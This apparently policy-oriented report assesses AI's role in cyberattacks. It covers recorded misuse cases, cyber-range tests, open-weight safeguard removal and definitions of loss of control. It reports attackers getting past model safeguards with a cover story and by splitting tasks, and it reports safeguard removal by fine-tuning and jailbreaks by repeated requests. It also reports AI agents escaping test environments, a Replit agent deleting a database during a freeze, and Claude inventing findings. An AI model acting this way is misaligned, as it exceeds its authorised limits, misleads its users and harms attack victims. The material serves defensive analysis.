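The clearest way to measure how much AI helps attackers would be a randomised trial in which similar people attack the same practice targets, half of them with AI. Recorded attacks have no control group, so investigators have to guess what the attacker would have managed without AI. These records are still the best evidence that AI contributes to real harm.

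### The 2025 cases: an extortionist and a state-sponsored group

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in a data theft campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords inside the networks, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then went through the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes.

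The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the data rather than lock the victims out of it, so backups, one of the Essential Eight, would not have removed the threat. The criminal was probably not a complete beginner, since the agent worked from a file of their preferred methods. Anthropic claims only that an individual would have found the campaign harder and slower by hand.

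Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The attack went as follows:

1. The human operators chose a target and told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm carrying out a defensive test.
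2. Their software divided the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and gave them to several copies of Claude.
3. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for a flaw and wrote code to exploit it.
4. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
5. Claude collected passwords, tested where they worked and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.
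6. A person decided which data to take.

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours, while a person worked for two to ten minutes.

That percentage measures how much of the work was automated, not how much more the attackers could accomplish. If a campaign would have taken people 100 days of work and they now do only 10 to 20 of them, the same team could in principle run five to ten campaigns in the same time. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Such errors, which also endanger companies' own security work, slow attackers down. If checking Claude's claims took another ten days per campaign, the team could run only three to five.

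The group also relied mostly on free, standard hacking tools. It was well resourced and could probably have attacked many of the same targets without AI, so AI mainly increased the speed and scale of its attacks.

### Cases from 2026

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) concludes that AI increases the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks. In one of its two examples, from June, an attacker built a laboratory in which AI agents looked up new attack techniques, tried them against different security products and reported which techniques escaped detection.

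The other, from February, is better evidence on novices. It appears to be the campaign described in AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). An individual or small group with low-to-medium skills used at least two commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which include firewalls, in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attacker scanned the internet for exposed login pages and tried commonly reused passwords on devices that required only a password.

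In one campaign that AWS examined, the attacker left AI-written plans and working notes on an unprotected server, so AWS could see the failures as well as the successes. The attacker could run the commands the AI supplied but could not adapt when a network differed from the plan. Even so, AWS judges that a campaign of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team.

Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 show more capable attackers, and AI agents doing more of the work:

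| Attackers | Reach | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage operation | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Rebuilt malware automatically when security products detected it |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock |
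| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 breached | Helped write code to exploit an unknown flaw in WordPress, the website software |
| Suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion network | Data from thousands of organisations, taken through one software supplier | Found ways through unfamiliar systems and built tools to export the data |

In a separate break-in, a suspected ShinyHunters member went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic notes that these attacks still depended on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. The two cases involving previously unknown flaws are only a slight exception, because finding new flaws is also an old technique. AI changed how much labour the attacks needed. Anthropic warns investigators that a sophisticated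 attack is no longer reliable evidence of a state attacker, which makes it harder to know whom to deter.

Anthropic's reports have a selection bias. The company sees only what people do with Claude, publishes its most notable cases and has a commercial interest in AI-based defence. Its broader dataset covers 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them used AI to try to make offensive tools such as malware. The figure doesn't measure how much damage they did with those tools.

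Evidence also comes from outside the AI companies. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has found intrusions by AI agents across government and critical infrastructure.

### Attacks on simulated networks

In controlled tests, the model acts alone, so there is no doubt about who did the work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on The Last Ones, a range with 32 steps from the first survey of the network to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, though it averaged 22 across its attempts.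 The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also solved a second range, Cooling Tower. In December 2026, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) added a much harder network, with stronger security controls and no route planted by the designers.

| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
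|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement from three to six could be chance. Twelve successes in twelve attempts, however, make a true rate below about 74% unlikely. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore looks more reliable on the hardest range than the first Mythos Preview was on a much easier one, and AISI published the two results less than eight months apart.

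Long attacks also make small improvements in a model's reliability look like sudden jumps. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model with a 96.3% chance of completing each step would finish the attack about three times in ten. With a 98.4% chance, it would finish about six times in ten.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest Zero Energy run took 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated computing cost of $50. A criminal who spent $50 per attempt would cover the computing bill if one attempt in 1,500 brought in a ransom of $75,000, the low end of the 2025 demands. Real attacks have other costs, but at that price it makes sense to attack organisations that were never worth an expert's time.

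The tests were easier than a real attack in several ways. Nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders, and AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Thesis9 adds that an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. On the earlier ranges, the model already had access to the network and faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms.

Safeguards matter, but the recorded attackers often got past them. The Chinese group did so by giving the model a cover story and splitting the work into small tasks. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Anthropic found that none of its 2026 cyber cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The recorded attacks are therefore evidence of how people use weaker models with safeguards, while the newest tests measure what stronger models can do without safeguards.

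Tests can also understate what a model can do. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the AI Security Institute's limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute warns that standard budgets may now be too small to show the full abilities of some models. A well-funded attacker could let the model run for longer.

### Time horizons

Success rates on different cyber ranges are hard to compare. The research organisation METR instead measures a model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

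The AI Security Institute cited METR results implying that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) puts the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, task length grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about sevenfold at the slower rate.

METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work, so they are only an indirect guide to hacking ability. AISI has also measured time horizons on cyber tasks. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the earlier trends, but AISI was not sure whether this marked a new, faster trend.

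The 50% threshold suits attackers better than it suits most users. A company would not keep an accountant who got half the invoices wrong, but an attacker who fails can try again. If each try has a 50% chance of success, four independent tries would give a 94% chance of at least one success, provided that the failures did not alert the victim.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI can also undermine a control that an organisation has applied correctly. Cryptography keeps data secret in transit and lets a computer check that an update comes from its maker. Security frameworks call for approved algorithms on the assumption that the mathematics behind them is sound.

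In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they say are not an immediate threat to the public.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not identify the affected cryptographic algorithms. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government have explained whether the flaws break those algorithms or only weaken the assumptions behind them. An organisation therefore cannot work out which of its systems are at risk.

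The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms that NIST standardised to withstand future quantum computers. They use different mathematics and do not share the newly found weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own migrations up from several years away to the first half of 2027. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Google and four other companies also signed, supports a faster switch across the internet.

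Replacing a flawed shared algorithm will be much harder than installing a patch. A browser's maker can fix a flaw in that browser, but a flaw in a shared algorithm affects every product that uses it, including devices that nobody has updated for years. The flaw can also expose old messages, because an eavesdropper may have stored them in encrypted form to read later.

AI has also exposed weaknesses in some newer cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It also improves an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected a system in use. CyberScoop describes further work by Anthropic that found theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, including the standard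 ML-KEM, but none serious enough to stop using them. These results are separate from the secret findings of December.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the timing is fortunate because the world is already replacing its old cryptographic algorithms, so AI can expose bad candidates before everyone depends on them. This is a good argument as long as some of the problems that cryptography relies on remain hard to solve. It is also a reason for organisations to build systems whose algorithms they can replace again.

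The companies oppose limits on this research because other laboratories could make the same discoveries. Two laboratories did make them separately, which supports the point but also suggests that keeping the methods secret will work only for a limited time. The case is evidence of uplift only for experts, since researchers with unreleased models found the weaknesses and nobody has reported a criminal using them.

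### Patch deadlines and exploit times

When a software maker releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, work out the flaw and write code to exploit it on computers that still run the old version. AI speeds up each of these steps. An organisation is exposed if attackers produce a working exploit before it installs the patch, and it stays exposed until the patch is installed.

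The November 2023 version of the Essential Eight maturity model gives organisations 48 hours from a patch's release to fix an internet-facing service if the vendor rates the flaw critical or a working exploit exists. For other flaws in such services, the deadline is two weeks. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate has warned that frontier AI is cutting exploit times from days to hours. The table uses five days and 12 hours as examples because the warning does not give a measured average.

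| Time taken to patch | Exposure if attackers need 5 days | Exposure if attackers need 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | None | 1.5 days |
| 2 weeks | 9 days | 13.5 days |
| 90 days | 85 days | 89.5 days |

The faster exploit adds 4.5 days of exposure for the two slower organisations. For the slowest, this is an increase of only about 5%, because it was already exposed for most of the period. The organisation that patches in 48 hours meets the strictest of these deadlines, yet its exposure rises from zero to a day and a half. AI therefore makes the deadline less effective even for organisations that meet it.

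Another problem with the two-week deadline is that it applies only while no working exploit exists. If one appears on the third day after the release, the deadline becomes 48 hours from the release, which has already passed.

An exposed system is broken into only if somebody attacks it. If attackers reach an exposed system at random about once every ten days, the chance of at least one attack in a day and a half is 14%. If AI lets them make three times as many attempts, the chance rises to 36%. This calculation leaves out flaws that attackers discover before a patch exists. The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's 2026 cases found more than a dozen possible flaws of that kind in one month. Such flaws leave an organisation exposed before its deadline for patching starts to run.

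Shorter patching deadlines would help, but a faulty update can stop a hospital or power station from working, so operators have good reason to test patches first. If a fix has to wait, taking the system off the public internet may be safer than rushing the update.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

The same abilities help defenders. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that AI had found in a single release of its Firefox browser. A software maker has advantages over attackers because it owns the design documents and can check code before anyone runs it, and one fix protects every user who installs it. If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, AI could eventually leave few for attackers to find.

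Firefox is close to the best case, however, because it normally updates itself. A water company may run its pumps on software whose maker has closed down, or may have to halt the plant to install an update. Each of the 271 published fixes can also help attackers find a flaw to exploit on the machines of users who have not updated.

Just Security points out that attackers have historically found and exploited flaws faster than defenders could repair them, and that regional utilities, healthcare providers and volunteer software maintainers already struggle to keep up. More bug reports can make this harder. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after receiving many poor AI-generated ones. If a team can check and repair ten flaws a week while AI reports 30 genuine ones, its backlog grows by 20 a week. Attackers with similar tools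 may find some of the same flaws.

AI can also help attackers evade detection faster. Once a security company recognised a piece of malware, the attacker used to need time and skilled labour to replace it. The Russian-speaking operation described in Anthropic's 2026 report used AI agents to watch for such detections and alter the malware until it was no longer detected. Defenders can automate their response too, but they have to get an update to every customer, while the attacker only has to change one program.

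In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the signatories expected attacks to become more numerous and complicated, but also said AI gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Many of these companies sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in raising the alarm. GAO found that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing generative AI's offensive or defensive abilities, so any overall verdict is premature. For now, AI seems likely to favour defenders of modern software that updates itself and attackers of old systems that do not.

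### Does basic security still stop most attacks?

AWS, AISI and the Australian government all recommend basic measures such as updates, strong access controls and good logs. If they are right, AI-assisted attackers should do badly against organisations that take these measures.

The FortiGate campaign fits that prediction well. The attacker's notes record repeated failures where the victim had installed patches or closed unneeded connections, and describe one victim's main systems as "well-protected". Requiring a second proof of identity at login would have blocked the stolen and guessed passwords the campaign depended on. But the attacker was fairly unskilled and used the AI services of early 2026.

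Stronger attackers are a harder test for existing defences. The Russian-speaking operation tricked people into approving the attackers' access through a genuine login service, a method that can work even when the victim uses two-factor authentication. The French-speaking activist hid malicious code in a victim's backups, so restoring them would have let the intruder back in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a test network with stronger controls than the earlier ranges, though no security team was defending it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after that result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience.

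Good defences sometimes protect one organisation by diverting the attacker to another. When the FortiGate attacker met good defences, they moved on to an easier victim. This helped the organisation that had installed its patches more than it helped the country. National rules on basic security therefore achieve most when they reach the weakest organisations.

Basic security measures can continue to stop most attacks while the damage grows. If they stop 95% of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed. If AI raises the number of attempts to 10,000 and they still stop 95%, 500 succeed. To keep the number at 50, they would have to stop 99.5%. Organisations therefore also need to limit what an intruder can do after getting in. They also need to decide in advance who may disconnect a system, because an attacker who can take over a company's cloud in three hours may finish before a manager can be reached for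 approval.

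## Misuse of open-weight models

Anthropic could describe the attacks in its reports because the attackers had used Claude through the company's own service, where staff could study their requests and close their accounts. When a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can run a private copy, and no company sees what the attacker does with it.

Misuse of open-weight models is a separate category because the developer has fewer ways to respond once the weights are released, although a victim such as a hospital suffers the same harm whichever kind of model the attacker used. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) sets out the main options that developers lose.

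| What a developer may want to do | Hosted model | Privately run open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice suspicious requests | Possible | Impossible |
| Ban a user | Possible, though the user may open another account | Impossible |
| Improve the safeguards | Applies to every user at once | Applies only to new releases |
| Withdraw the model | Possible | Impossible, because copies remain |

Software patches work because users want the fix, but someone who uses an open-weight model to write malware has no reason to install a version that refuses to write it. Releasing a safer version therefore does not stop misuse of the copies already in circulation.

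Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can monitor for misuse much as Anthropic does, but an attacker can avoid the host by downloading the weights. Licences are also unlikely to deter a criminal gang. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot requires some businesses that sell access to its Kimi K3 model to sign a separate agreement.

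### The Safety Gap Toolkit

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides an early measurement of how much safeguards reduce a model's "effective dangerous capabilities", which it defines as the model's capacity to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in that capacity before and after someone removes the safeguards.

Measuring this directly would require a set of dangerous questions with correct answers, which would be unsafe to publish. The researchers therefore multiplied two scores. One was the share of harmful requests a model complied with, as judged by another AI model. The other was its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related but mostly harmless knowledge, which models rarely refuse to answer.

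Researchers tested models from Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They removed the safeguards by training the model further on a small set of examples or by editing the weights directly.

With safeguards, the Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, compared with as many as 95% without safeguards. Accuracy hardly changed, so the safeguards had suppressed the models' knowledge without removing it.

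Accuracy also rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest. The table shows why this widens the gap. For simplicity, it assumes that both models comply with 5% of requests before removal and 95% after.

| Model | Accuracy | Score with safeguards | Score without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 55% | 3% | 52% |
| Largest | 85% | 4% | 81% |

The two models look almost equally safe with their safeguards on, but removing the safeguards raises the risk about one and a half times as much for the bigger model as for the smaller one. A government that tested only the version a developer released would therefore miss most of the risk.

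Good Ancestors quotes the 5% and 95% figures in its cybersecurity submission without mentioning that they come from biology questions. The 95% figure is a maximum, not an average. Answering quiz questions doesn't show that a model can break into a network, and a model may be less accurate on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones used in their place. Removing safeguards by further training lowered scores on ordinary questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although removing them by editing the weights lowered scores only slightly.

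Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Earlier research cited by Dombrowski and colleagues found that training a model even on harmless material can make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service and then offers it to the public should therefore test the safeguards again, even if the original model passed.

### Safeguards built to resist removal

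Developers could address this problem much better if safeguards survived tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, including five models with extra protection designed to resist it.

An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge, because careless tampering can leave a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be much help. Even with this condition, all 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests.

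These 21 models had at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than the models that now worry governments. But there is little reason to expect size alone to protect the weights, and the safety gap in the earlier study grew with model size.

Defences often look stronger in their designers' own tests than in independent ones. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that designers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while the best result in other researchers' tests was several hundred. Defences against prompt injection had failed similarly once attackers could adapt to them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) adds to the negative evidence. Researchers are still working on defences, for example in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026),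 but past failures are a good reason to wait for independent tests before relying on a new method.

A developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data. This is more promising against biological weapons than against hacking. A model can be trained to program well without material on growing pathogens, but it needs material on software flaws to be able to fix them, and an attacker can use the same capability.

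Attackers may not need to remove the safeguards from several recent models. AISI met little resistance when it tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied after the request was repeated a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time and never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but their results are consistent with AISI's findings on the other Chinese models.

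Good Ancestors defines open-weight misuse as requiring someone to strip a model's safeguards. This is too narrow because it excludes misuse of models that never had effective safeguards. A better definition includes any malicious use of a model that its developer can no longer control.

### How far open-weight models trail

The best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are still better at hacking than the best open-weight ones. AISI measures the gap by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and comparing their release dates. In July 2026 it put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

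That estimate is a range partly because the gap varies with the kind of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On cyber ranges, which require longer attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches a similar figure for GLM-5.3 using an index from the research organisation Epoch AI.

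AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, gives the latest estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models. AISI found that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and on three new networks the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June.

On one of these networks, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, as Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, but neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could. None of the networks had human defenders.

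A single benchmark can be misleading. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public test of finding software flaws, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

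Finding a flaw and exploiting it fully are different skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American test of the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in an average of 20.

*How far behind are open models* estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by four to six months on public tests of general ability and by eight to ten months on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public tests because developers can prepare for them. Estimates from private tests such as AISI's ranges therefore deserve more weight.

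Measuring open-weight models' lag in months also leaves out price. AISI estimates that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts help if failures are partly due to chance, but not if the model can't do a necessary step.

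### What the lag gives defenders

Suppose the ability of the best closed models doubles every *d* months and open-weight models trail by *L* months. When a closed model gains a new ability, defenders have *L* months before anyone can download a model that matches it. By then, the best closed models are 2^(L/d) times as capable as the downloadable one.

For example, suppose the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, and open-weight models lag closed ones by six months. If a closed model released in January can complete tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, an open-weight model can do the same in July. By then, the best closed model can complete tasks that would take that person about 28 hours (10 × 2^(6/4)).

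The result depends on which doubling time and lag go into the formula. METR's recent doubling time for software tasks was 3.6 months. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives 5.7 months for hacking tasks, based on models released since 2024. The table combines each doubling time with the low and high ends of AISI's estimate of the lag.

| Doubling time | Closed models' lead with a 4-month lag | Closed models' lead with a 7-month lag |
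|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2.2 times | 3.8 times |
| 5.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |

These multiples compare the length of task that models can complete, so they do not mean a closed model is twice or four times as dangerous. The formula also assumes steady progress, but AISI found that two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

Faster progress increases closed models' lead over open-weight models but does not give defenders more time. The lead also does little to help a defender who cannot use the closed model. In June 2026, according to Martin, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. An Australian hospital affected by such an order would have to rely on others to find flaws in its software during the months before attackers had a similar model.

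Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but a hospital that uses the software still has to install the fixes. The four to seven months before closed-model abilities become freely available is a short time for replacing old equipment. Several generations of those abilities could become freely available during one three-year phase of Australia's cyber strategy.

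Browser makers often publish a fix in their code some time before users receive it, so even software that updates itself can be vulnerable in the interval. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to attack Firefox during this period. No provider's safeguards stopped it, and it succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each.

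The low cost per attack excludes more than $100,000 the researchers spent on preparation and earlier trials. A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed. The most useful remedy they propose is for software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, and then release them faster. This does not require controlling the model.

### Evidence of criminal use

The evidence that criminals could use open-weight models is stronger than the evidence that they have caused much damage with them. Good Ancestors mentions 212 malicious AI services that researchers found on underground markets, including WormGPT and FraudGPT. It also mentions Xanthorox, a platform built for cyberattacks, but does not specify which models these services run on. A seller could be using an altered open-weight model, or adding a jailbreak to customers' requests and passing them to a hosted model.

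Most of the well-documented attacks involved hosted models, but this partly reflects selection bias in Anthropic's reports. If half the attackers using Claude switched to a private model, Anthropic's count of cases would fall by half even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Victims may recover an attacker's malware or commands without being able to tell which model wrote them.

Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that private AI agents could help criminal groups with many parts of their work, from breaking into a network to expanding their access across it. This is a forecast, but it is plausible because hosted agents have already done such work.

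Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that people have exaggerated the danger. He had written that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as the first Mythos model, with little public evidence of much change more than a month after its release. He inferred that publishing Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends in cybercrime without causing a disaster.

Within weeks, a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks had some people talking about a "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by his view, but he says he is nervous about it and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for what is coming. The timing does not show that open-weight models caused the October incidents. But one quiet month was never strong evidence of safety either, because it takes time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to discover what they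 did.

### The argument for restricting release

The argument for stopping developers from publishing highly capable models can be stated in five premises. Defenders of openness have an answer to each, though some answers are much better than others.

1. **Capable open-weight models help attackers.** They help defenders too. SC Media reports that GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, used it to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. An organisation can also run such a model privately, so a hospital could examine its security logs without sending patient data to a foreign company. This answer is weaker for old software that nobody maintains.

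2. **Safeguards do not survive publication.** The tests support this premise. Supporters of openness can reply that hosted safeguards fail as well, since a Chinese state-sponsored group got past Claude's with a cover story. The comparison is fair, but Anthropic was able to detect that campaign and respond to it, which nobody could have done if the group had been running its own copy.

3. **A developer cannot reverse a harmful release.** For legitimate users, permanence is an advantage, because no supplier can change or withdraw a model they depend on. The American order on Mythos shows that reliance on a few foreign suppliers is a real risk. Open weights reduce that dependence, though a downloaded model may contain a backdoor. A dangerous model may also become less useful to attackers as people repair the flaws it can find, but only where they install the repairs.

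4. **The added harm outweighs the benefits.** This is the least certain premise. Nobody has a reliable count of attacks that depended on open-weight models, or of attacks that defenders prevented with them. Lambert's argument weakens confident predictions of disaster, but the models available to attackers are improving every few months, so past damage is a poor guide to future damage.

5. **A restriction would keep these models away from attackers.** One country's law does not bind developers elsewhere, and the GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models all come from China. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June 2026 warning from the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States as an acceptance that governments can no longer confine these abilities to well-meaning users.

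The fifth premise is the weakest part of the case for a national ban. Such a ban delays attackers only if the blocked model would have been better than any they can already download from abroad. Otherwise, it mainly affects law-abiding companies and researchers. An agreement that included China would avoid this problem, although it could not recall copies already in circulation.

Developers can also give defenders a head start by delaying the release of a model's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access. Two weeks is also the Essential Eight's deadline for less urgent patches to internet-facing services. Even if a partner found a flaw on the first day and the software maker published a fix the same day, an organisation that took the full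 two weeks to install it would finish only as the weights came out. A delay of two or three months would give defenders considerably more protection.

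## Loss of control over an AI system

In a loss of control, even an AI system's operator cannot readily stop or correct it. A developer that keeps a model's weights private can normally switch the model off, but nobody can switch off copies already in circulation. The severe forms of loss of control remain hypothetical, but in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had reached the internet from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

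### Rival definitions

Good Ancestors defines loss of control as an AI laboratory losing control of a model through mechanisms such as self-replication, recursive self-improvement (a system repeatedly making itself more capable) or bypassing containment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible".

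The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An example safety framework by METR (2025) repeats this wording.

Each approach has a weakness. Good Ancestors' definition includes an escape that lasts five minutes, but could exclude an agent that stays on the systems it runs and locks out their administrators. The international report's definition is hard to apply during an emergency, because an operator may not know in the first hour how much recovery will cost. The European wording has a threshold so low that it could cover the Replit agent that deleted a database during a freeze, since its user could not reliably direct it, although the European code is meant for much larger risks.

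The term "loss of control" has become very broad. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, notes that a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails technically qualifies. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that much of the literature never explains what being in control means. Some definitions also include passive loss of control, in which people hand decisions over to AI until they can no longer take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both passive and active loss of control. In the active kind, which is the more direct concern for cybersecurity, a system undermines the measures meant to control it.

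A graded scale avoids some of these disputes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes one based on severity (how much harm people suffer) and persistence (how hard the loss of control is to interrupt). A "deviation" is low on both, "bounded" loss of control is severe but possible to interrupt, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent.

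### An escape that lasts an hour

Loss of control also differs from a single unauthorised action in that it persists. The operator cannot stop the agent, or cannot take back what would let it continue, such as copies of itself, stolen passwords and accounts it has created. Permanent damage alone does not qualify, so Andrew's gym assistant was not a case of loss of control when it cancelled a stranger's booking. He could not reverse the cancellation, but he could still have closed the assistant.

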